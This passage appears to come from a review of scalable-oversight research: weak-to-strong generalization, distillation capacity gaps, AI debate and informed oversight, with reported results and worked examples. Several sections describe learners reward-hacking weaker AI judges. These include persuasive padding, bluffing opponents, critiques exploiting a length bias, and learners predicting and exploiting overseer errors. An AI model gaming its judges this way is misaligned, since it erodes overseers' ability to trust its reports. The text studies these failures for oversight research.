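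Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 84%. The PGR is then 12/24, or 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student only matched its supervisor, and 100% means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy. A larger student usually has a higher ceiling, so its PGR can be lower even if it is more accurate.

The results depended heavily on the task. Here the gap is the difference in pretraining compute.

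| Task | PGR with plain copying | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% across small gaps | PGR fell |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stayed low |

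The language tasks may have gone well because the largest models could nearly do them already. On seven of these tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and the largest models often did about as well as they did after fine-tuning. The weak labels therefore had to teach the student which task to do more than how to do it. The poor result on preferences matters more for oversight, because a reward model trained on weak labels could pass their errors on to every chatbot trained on its scores. Burns and colleagues didn't go on to train chatbots this way.

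They also tried a confidence loss, which adds a term that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they differ from the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain copying. That makes sense, because trusting the student over the supervisor helps only if the student is usually right when they disagree.

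Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising models more capable than people might be harder. Such models may be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make those mistakes easy to copy. Also, the pretraining data for the students in these experiments included a great deal of competent human work, but there may be no examples of superhuman work to train on.

### Why the student leaves some mistakes behind

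If a supervisor is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, a student that was always right would agree with it 70% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to memorise them.

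Longer training made the copying problem worse. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on preferences, but this isn't a usable method because finding that moment requires correct labels.

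A plausible explanation is that the correct labels follow a pattern the student already learned in pretraining, while a small model's mistakes follow no pattern it can recognise. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove something similar for small networks that classify image-like data. They give the example of recognising a dog by its face, which is easy, or its tail, which is harder. Their teacher can learn only the easy feature, so it does no better than guessing on pictures that show just the tail. When a picture shows both, the teacher can label it correctly from the face. The student can learn both features, so it can learn from these pictures what a tail looks like, then recognise tails in pictures that the teacher gets wrong.

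This works only if enough pictures show both features. With plenty of data, the student's error on new pictures falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with some of its training labels. But in the experiments, a student trained until it fitted every label had an error close to the teacher's. With less data, the student memorises irrelevant details of individual pictures, and whether this does any harm depends on the number of examples.

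### How disagreement measures the gain

In 2024, Charikar and colleagues linked the student's gain to how far it disagrees with its teacher after training. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate the result for squared error. Suppose that the functions a student can learn form a flat space, such as all weighted sums of some fixed features. Suppose also that the truth, f, lies in this space. The student's predictions, s, are the point in the space closest to the teacher's predictions, g. Then, by Pythagoras' theorem,

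$$\|g-f\|^2=\|s-f\|^2+\|g-s\|^2$$

so the teacher's error equals the student's error plus their disagreement. In other words, the student improves on the teacher by exactly the amount that it fails to copy.

Suppose four items all have a true value of 10, and the student can learn only one number for all of them. It will learn the average of the teacher's labels.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
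| Labels | 13, 9, 13, 9 | 13, 11, 13, 11 |
| Teacher's mean squared error | 5 | 5 |
| Number the student learns | 11 | 12 |
| Student's squared error | 1 | 4 |
| Disagreement | 4 | 1 |

The teachers are equally accurate, but teacher A's mistakes partly cancel out, while teacher B's are all in the same direction and the student inherits most of them. Li and Cai argue from results like this that a supervisor's value depends on the errors that remain in the student after training. They prove that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than weighting them by the errors the student will inherit.

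However, disagreement is not always a good sign. A student that can't represent the truth may disagree with its teacher because of its own limits. In that case, the gain is the error the student filters out minus the error its limits add, and it can be negative.

It may be impossible to tell these cases apart without correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisor labels and trained students. In one, a student of the first supervisor has a squared error 3 points lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 point higher. Only the correct labels differ, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which situation applies. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose between the supervisors, and the number needed depends on how the candidate students differ rather than on their size. This is a reason to train a student on each supervisor's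 labels and compare the students on a small set with trusted labels.

The proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels, such as a single layer fitted on top of a frozen network. Fine-tuning a whole language model doesn't meet the linearity condition.

### A gain without a gap

A student can outperform its teacher even when the two have equal capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove this for linear regression in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their teacher and student have the same features and training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The teacher learns from correct labels with added noise, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

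If m is smaller than the number of parameters, many solutions fit the teacher's predictions, and training finds the one with the smallest weights. That solution reproduces only the part of the teacher that the m inputs reveal. The student outperforms the teacher if the missing part contains more of the teacher's noise than of its useful signal. With too few inputs, the student learns too little of the signal, and with too many, it also copies the noise. Depending on the noise and the structure of the data, the student may do better than the teacher over one range of m, over two separate ranges, or whenever m is below the number of parameters.

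Zeinalpour and Najafi call whatever limits the copying an "active bottleneck". When the student has more features than the teacher, the bottleneck can be either the number of labels or the number of features. If labels are scarcer, adding too many of them eventually destroys the student's gain over the teacher. If features are scarcer, extra labels help, but the student still needs a minimum number of features to beat the teacher. The same strength gap can therefore produce a gain or a loss, depending on the amount of data.

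There is similar evidence from language models. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) in which the student's advantage over a weaker teacher shrank towards zero as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew, even when the student had much more capacity. Burns and colleagues expected the same in the extreme case where a student perfectly fits unlimited weak labels, which gives a PGR of zero.

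### Whether a closer teacher is better

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tests weak supervision on chatbots that already follow instructions. Its method compares a small model before and after preference training and generates answers favouring the words this training made more likely. The larger model first copies these answers, then learns by DPO to prefer them to its own. The table shows averages over four scores from two chat benchmarks. The small models had 3 billion parameters and came from the same families as the larger ones.

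| Training given to the larger model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Copying the small model before its preference training | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Copying the small model after its preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Copying with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Contrastive method | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Training the larger models to copy the small model, as it was before its preference training, made them much worse. These students could already write good answers, unlike the purely pretrained ones that Burns and colleagues used, so imitating a weaker model could harm them more. The confidence loss had worked on questions with two possible answers, but on open-ended writing it also left the students well below their starting point.

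The paper reports that the contrastive method helped more when the two models were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from a teacher of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. But the larger teacher was also a better one, and in the equal-sized case the model was learning from itself. The comparison therefore can't show whether the smaller gap or the better supervision caused the larger gain.

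Larger students also gained more. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Both students were roughly twice the size of their teachers, so the size ratio alone doesn't determine the gain.

It is also unclear whether the smaller teachers were weaker at this task. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher averaged 37.8 on the same benchmarks after ordinary preference training, slightly more than the 35.2 the larger model averaged before it learned from this teacher.

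### Using a weak teacher as a direction

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, also use the difference between two small models, but to adjust the student's word probabilities directly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word at each point. Copying these would pull the student down wherever the teacher is worse. Yu and colleagues instead build a target from the student's original logits:

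$$z_{\text{target}}=z_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})$$

Here z⁺ comes from the better of the two small models, z⁻ from the worse one, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose there are two possible next words and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.5. A small model gave it 0.2 before reinforcement learning and 0.4 afterward. Copying the small model would lower the student's probability to 0.4. But reinforcement learning multiplied the small model's odds of the right word by 2.67. Applying the same change to the student, with α = 1, would raise its probability to 0.73.

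The student in the experiments was Qwen3-8B. The table shows average accuracy on four maths and three coding benchmarks.

| Source of the direction | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning, minus the same model before it | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4B model minus 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B model with a correct hint, minus the same model with a wrong one | 18.4 | 58.7 |

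The large gain in maths came from a teacher that had fewer parameters than the student but was much better at maths. After reinforcement learning, this 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.8, compared with the student's 17.0. Ordinary on-policy distillation from it raised the student's score to 46.5. Using the direction added 5.3 points to that, which put the student ahead of its teacher. In code, the student fell slightly short of its teacher's 61.5.

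In the last two rows of the table, every source was weaker than the student, and the gains were much smaller. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.9 in maths without reinforcement learning. The hints also added outside information, since writing a correct one requires a reference solution. The main results for the direction based on model size don't include a student that simply copied the 4-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much of the 6-point gain in maths came from subtracting the smaller model.

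A small α hardly changes the student, but performance on most benchmarks fell once α became too large. Yu and colleagues suggest that the target had then moved too far from what the student could learn. This is also the usual explanation for why a very strong model can be a bad teacher.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

Companies often use a large model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run, a process called distillation. Researchers have repeatedly found that improving the teacher helps the student only up to a point, after which further improvement makes the student worse. They call this the capacity gap.

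In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the best teacher size for a given student. They pruned GPT-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, removing the least useful parts of each. The pruned model, the student, then learned from the original, with a loss that gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the real next word. The best teacher had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. A straight line fitted the pairs of student and best-teacher sizes almost perfectly, although each family offered only four to six teacher sizes.

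They then made 3-billion-parameter students from much larger models. The student columns show accuracy on general reasoning (BBH), school maths (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval).

| Teacher | Share of parameters kept | Teacher's maths score | Student's reasoning | Student's maths | Student's coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 14.1 | 31.6 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23% | 24.1 | 30.0 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
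| Llama 2 70B | 4% | 53.4 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 48.8 | 32.1 | 10.4 | 18.5 |

Among the Llama 2 models, larger teachers produced worse students, as the law predicts. But the experiment included no teacher smaller than 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that 2.5 times the student's size is the best ratio at this scale.

Pruning is also a serious confound, because each student started as a cut-down copy of its own teacher, so a larger teacher meant heavier cuts. The student of the 70-billion-parameter model began with 4% of its teacher's network. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as good at maths as the 70-billion-parameter model, yet its student did better on all three tests than any student of a Llama 2 model. Its training data and vocabulary were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests a teacher's skill at a task doesn't by itself make it a bad teacher.

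### Teacher quality and the U-shaped curve

Busbridge and colleagues avoided this confound by training students with distillation from the start instead of pruning them from their teachers. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers measured quality by cross-entropy on real text, where lower values mean better predictions.

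They varied the teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on separately. Both affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher that has trained for a long time can therefore be just as unsuitable as a large one. As the teacher's loss fell, the student's loss first fell and then rose, giving a U-shaped curve. Their formula for the student's loss is

$$L_S=L_T+h\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad h=L_T^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d\,\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/k}\right)^{-c_1k}$$

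L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the amount of text the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data.

The term after L_T measures how badly the student imitates its teacher. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises h, and eventually the loss from poorer imitation outweighs the gain. Larger students and longer training shrink the imitation term, so stronger students can benefit from stronger teachers. The formula predicts that a student will always do slightly worse than its teacher, but some students in the experiments did better than theirs, so it must be only approximate in those cases.

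The gap between teacher and student matters because the same teacher can be too strong for one student and right for a larger one. The relevant gap is between the teacher's loss and the loss the student could achieve alone, and size is only a proxy for it. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the rule from Zhang and colleagues is a special case that holds when every teacher has trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing budget, because a teacher's size then determines its loss.

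A good teacher also matters less when data is plentiful. With enough text or computation, students trained on ordinary text always caught up with distilled ones. Distillation was more efficient when text or computation was limited, provided that the teacher already existed or had other uses.

### Why a target can be too complex

A student copying a very strong teacher does not always learn what it can and ignore the rest. Busbridge and colleagues show why, using a model in which the truth is a weighted sum of patterns. The teacher and student can each use only a limited number of patterns, and the total size of their weights is also limited.

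Suppose the truth contains four patterns, each with a weight of 1, and the student can learn only the first two. For both the teacher and the student, the squared weights can sum to at most 1. A teacher that uses more patterns must then give each one a smaller weight, and the student copies the teacher's weights for the patterns it can learn.

| Patterns the teacher uses | Weight on each | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
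|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.54 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

The teacher keeps improving as it learns more patterns, but after it has learned two, the student gets worse. The teacher reduces the weights of the patterns the student can learn, which makes room for patterns the student can't learn. The student would do better with the larger weights, but the teacher's answers reflect only the reduced ones.

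Busbridge and colleagues found the same effect in small neural networks. Each input was a list of 0s, 1s and 2s with one position marked. If the marked number was 0, the answer was its position. Otherwise the network had the harder task of finding another position with the same number. As the teacher grew, a medium-sized student first improved and then got worse. The same happened when they kept a large teacher at one size and trained it on more data. Very small students failed with any teacher, and large students could match their teachers. The effect appeared only if the task mixed easy and hard cases.

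An overly complex target gives the student plenty of gradient, unlike a flat reward, but it leads to a poor compromise. In the table above, the teacher with four patterns gives perfectly clear targets, and the student hits the two it can reach. Pushing the student harder towards the same target would not help, so it needs a different one, which could come from a less capable teacher, real text, or a model between the student and the teacher in strength.

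The evidence for the capacity gap comes mainly from students that copy the teacher's full probabilities. Many companies release only their models' text, so a student often has to copy that instead. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for text but haven't tested this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the capacity gap may matter less with text, because it reveals much less of what the teacher has learned than the probabilities do, leaving the student less to imitate.

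## Debate as help for a judge weaker than the learner

A judge that is weaker than its learner will miss some of the learner's mistakes. Debate keeps the same judge and adds an opponent, a model about as strong as the learner, that looks for those mistakes and points them out. The judge then has fewer mistakes to find on its own, but it still has to decide whether each objection is sound.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning. After training, a model can answer questions without debating.

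"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can easily see why they matter.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

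Debate can in principle settle questions that would take the judge far too long to check directly. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the learner claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks for separate counts for the numbers below 500 and the numbers from 500 up. The two counts must add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong count, and the learner has to split that range the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime, but the opponent has to know which half is wrong in every round.

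If both debaters played perfectly, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one debater, the same judge could only check answers to problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the proposal relies on assumptions, mainly that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues also expect the judge to need some minimum level of ability. Debate adds a second strength gap to manage, between the debaters, whom they expect to need roughly equal strength because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using one network for both debaters gives them equal ability, but speaking first or second may still be an advantage.

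Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The experiment had no condition in which a single debater chose all six pixels, so some of this gain may have come from better-chosen pixels rather than from the opposition between the debaters.

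### Mixed results without training

Most later studies used existing language models as debaters and didn't train them on the judge's verdicts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool verified the quotations. For comparison, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

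| Help given to the judge | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, whereas a more persuasive lone model made it less accurate. However, the judge in this experiment lacked information rather than ability, since it was 92.5% accurate when it could read the story.

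Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judge was one of four models. On six of the tasks, the judge had all the information the debaters had. The table covers the five of those six that were text-only.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
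|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters. Even the two judges of intermediate strength gained little or nothing. Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference.

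Debate did better when compared with a more realistic alternative, in which a lone model chose its own answer and defended it. Weak judges mostly accepted that answer, right or wrong. With an opponent present, they noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones.

### The opponent has to know something the judge doesn't

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle (ARC-AGI-2), and a second copy of that model, acting as its opponent, said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution without an opponent. The last column shows the gain from adding the opponent, in points of macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance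 on right and wrong solutions equally.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

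The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and the last two are too small to distinguish from zero.

On code, debate helped only when the opponent was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It didn't help in the gpt-oss pairing, where the opponent was slightly worse at this than the judge, or in the last Qwen pairing, where the opponent was only 0.7 points better. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results, because debate helped a judge that was 8.5 points below its debater but not judges that were 8.7 and 13.2 points below theirs.

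The judges also used the objections differently. Where debate helped, the judges nearly always checked the solution for themselves. The other two judges checked less once an opponent had spoken. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Each of the five pairings had both a better-informed opponent and a judge that checked its claims, or neither, so the experiment can't show whether one matters without the other. Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis because they tested so few pairings.

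In a later write-up with an added maths task, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues describe the condition differently, reporting that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. This fits Gemma's failure in the 2024 experiments, but the threshold can't simply be a success rate on the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved one logic puzzle in eight and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and didn't benefit.

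Where debate did help, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions (its false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points) and rejected correct ones about as often as before. That is encouraging for training, because a learner can exploit false positives. Nearly all the benefit came from the opponent's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

### Training a learner against a weaker judge

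A judge that gives better verdicts on a fixed set of answers may not produce a better learner. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), an early training study, measured the judge's accuracy rather than the learner's improvement. The judge was 4 points more accurate with fully trained debaters, while training models to persuade it without an opponent brought no such gain. But the judge did about as well when the two debaters couldn't see each other's arguments, so refutation seems to have contributed little.

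Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the learner instead, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The learner was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition-style maths problems, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

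To check that the judge was weaker, the researchers had it solve the problems itself. It got 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the validation problems right. The learner began slightly below this level and soon passed it. At its best under debate, the learner was only about 8 percentage points ahead of the judge.

Each debate had three steps:

1. The learner reasoned privately and wrote a solution.
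2. The same network, with a different prompt, acted as the opponent and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.

The learner's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the opponent's was 1 − r. If six of eight votes favoured the learner, it got 0.75 and the opponent got 0.25. The network trained on both roles. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw only the solution.

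Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's skill with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

Here t and f are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, p is the share of answers that are right, and a is the share the judge accepts. The MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 65 of those and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. This judge is correct 70% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.15 because it accepts nearly everything. The researchers counted a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

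The baseline learner hacked the judge quickly. Its reward kept rising even though its accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell. The learner had started adding text meant to sway the verdict rather than solve the problem. One tactic appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

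With debate, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and the learner's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Taking the judge alone as the baseline and the correct answers as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

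$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage sounds larger than the 2-point gain behind it, and it is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, the PGR would be 23%. The intervals are probably too narrow, since they were calculated as if repeated attempts at the same problem were independent, and the ceiling comes from a single training run.

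Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak, and for practical purposes they seem right. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that must be stopped at the right moment is hard to use.

Part of this stability could have come from slower training, though. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the learner to write solutions. Both changes would delay hacking as well as learning. A baseline with the same slowdown would show how much of the stability came from the opponent, but the paper doesn't report one.

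### Whether the opponent needs training too

In preliminary runs, debate did no better than the baseline when the opponent didn't train or when draws were allowed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the opponent has to train alongside the learner.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 using a stand-in for training that needs less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and the researchers selected whichever scored best with a weaker judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge an ordinary critique of each solution removed this effect. Selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no clear further gain.

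The two findings may differ because selection puts much less pressure on the judge than training does. A learner that trains for many steps can find a strategy for getting around a fixed opponent, while the best of 20 existing solutions is unlikely to contain one. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests and acknowledges that its method could miss small benefits from a better opponent.

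### Making the judge weaker still

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared the baseline and the ordinary debate with a longer debate in which the learner also replied to the critique.

The learner hacked the weakened judge faster than the stronger one. The judge's MCC fell most in the baseline, less with a critique, and least with a critique and a reply. The learner's accuracy ranked the same way, from lowest in the baseline to highest with the reply. With the reply, the learner was nearly as accurate as it had been after ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Adding the reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, whose performance was already stable.

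So a weaker judge benefited more from hearing the learner and opponent argue. The reverse happened with Gemma and with the two weaker judges in Elasky's experiments, where debate gave no benefit. The difference may be that the weakened Flash Lite could still follow an argument that it had no room to work out for itself. Extra rounds may matter more during training, when the opponent is learning to mislead the judge and the learner needs a chance to answer. In Arcadia's results, adding a reply raised accuracy on coding problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

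The debates were unimpressive. With the weakened judge, the opponent relied mainly on bluffs and false accusations, and the learner's replies became just as aggressive. Turning off the judge's reasoning also changes both the judge's own skill and the gap between judge and learner, so the experiment can't show which of the two determines how fast hacking develops, the question Wang examined.

### Balancing the debaters

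The opponent can also exploit the judge. In early runs without word limits, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the learner's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They attribute the opponent's advantage to the order of play, since the opponent can read the solution and tailor its attack, while the learner has to write a solution that will survive any objection.

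An opponent can be too persuasive, because the learner learns to be right from the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

| Opponent | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Points out real mistakes | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| Talks the judge into rejecting nearly everything | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

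In the last row, the learner gets almost the same reward whatever it writes. This resembles gradient starvation, but it happens because the judge is too easily persuaded, not because it is too strong. Starvation alone would make accuracy stall, so the collapse suggests that the learner was also trying to win its few remaining votes in ways unrelated to correct maths.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words the opponent became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the learner's accuracy stayed stable. Irving and colleagues had suggested other remedies for an advantage from the order of play, such as having both sides speak at once or giving one side a head start in points. Speaking at once wouldn't work for an opponent that criticises a finished solution.

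Word limits also have a drawback, since an opponent with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. The judge's limits are another obstacle. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the learner and used the correct answers to train only the opponent. The opponent learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

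The opponent's honesty mattered less than one might expect. One prompt told the opponent to confirm correct solutions, but training taught it to attack them anyway. With the weakened judge, the researchers also prompted the learner to give wrong answers and the opponent to mislead the judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the learner's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the opponent to a lawyer who argues a case whatever its merits. After training, they use only the learner's first solution, so they can tolerate a dishonest opponent as long as the learner's answers improve.

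### When critiques led to more hacking

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge. Their learner became more accurate, but hacking got worse as the opponent increasingly won with spurious critiques.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their learner could already solve and check nearly as well as the problem set allowed. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team artificially weakened the learner by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the learner still had much to gain from better maths and better critiques. That would make honest improvement a more rewarding strategy than it was in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, but no experiment has varied problem difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

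The two sets of results may also be more similar than they look. Kenton's opponent misled the judge too until the researchers limited its critiques, and they now regard a misleading opponent as the default outcome of debate training with current models. Both studies found that a learner can become more accurate while its opponent misleads the judge, at least for a time.

### How far the maths results might carry over

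All this training used maths problems with answers that a program can check. Debate would be most useful for tasks without such answers, such as open-ended research, where a judge may find it harder to tell a valid objection from one that is merely persuasive. But maths may have made the judge's job harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so even after the opponent had exposed a real mistake, the judge might have had to work out the answer for itself.

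The learner and judge were also similar models with similar training, so the results may not apply to people overseeing a system far more capable than themselves. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and measuring the results with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. However, in Liu and colleagues' experiments on chatbot instructions, a learner ended up fooling this kind of judge.

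## Spanning a large gap with a chain of overseers

Debate helps a weak judge oversee a learner that has already overtaken it. Other proposals try to keep the learner from overtaking its overseer. A slightly stronger overseer trains each model, which then helps to oversee the next one. This replaces the large gap between people and the most capable system with a series of small ones.

Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate, has long argued that an overseer should be smarter than the agent it trains and should see some of the agent's reasoning. A smarter overseer can think of most of the tricks the agent might try, and seeing the agent's reasoning helps it find the rest.

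### What a smarter overseer can miss

Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer enough information about how the learner reached its answer. *Informed oversight*, by the LessWrong contributor jessicat (2016), explains why greater intelligence alone may not solve it. The overseer's scores can differ from the answers' true values without misleading the learner, provided that the learner can't predict the errors. Similarly, an investor who knows that a share price is wrong can't profit without knowing whether it is too high or too low. If the learner can predict the errors, it can get higher scores by choosing answers that the overseer overrates.

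A weaker learner can sometimes predict the errors because it knows how it produced the answer. In one of jessicat's examples, the learner solves a sudoku that has many solutions but hands in only part of its solution, and the overseer must decide whether the rest of the grid can be completed. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its own solutions won't match the learner's part.

Another example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The learner should produce a random string of characters, but not by applying the function to an input that starts with 111. The two kinds of string look the same, so the overseer has to give them the same score, and the learner gets no signal about which kind to produce. This resembles gradient starvation, but the scores are flat because the overseer lacks information, and a more capable overseer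 would give equally flat ones.

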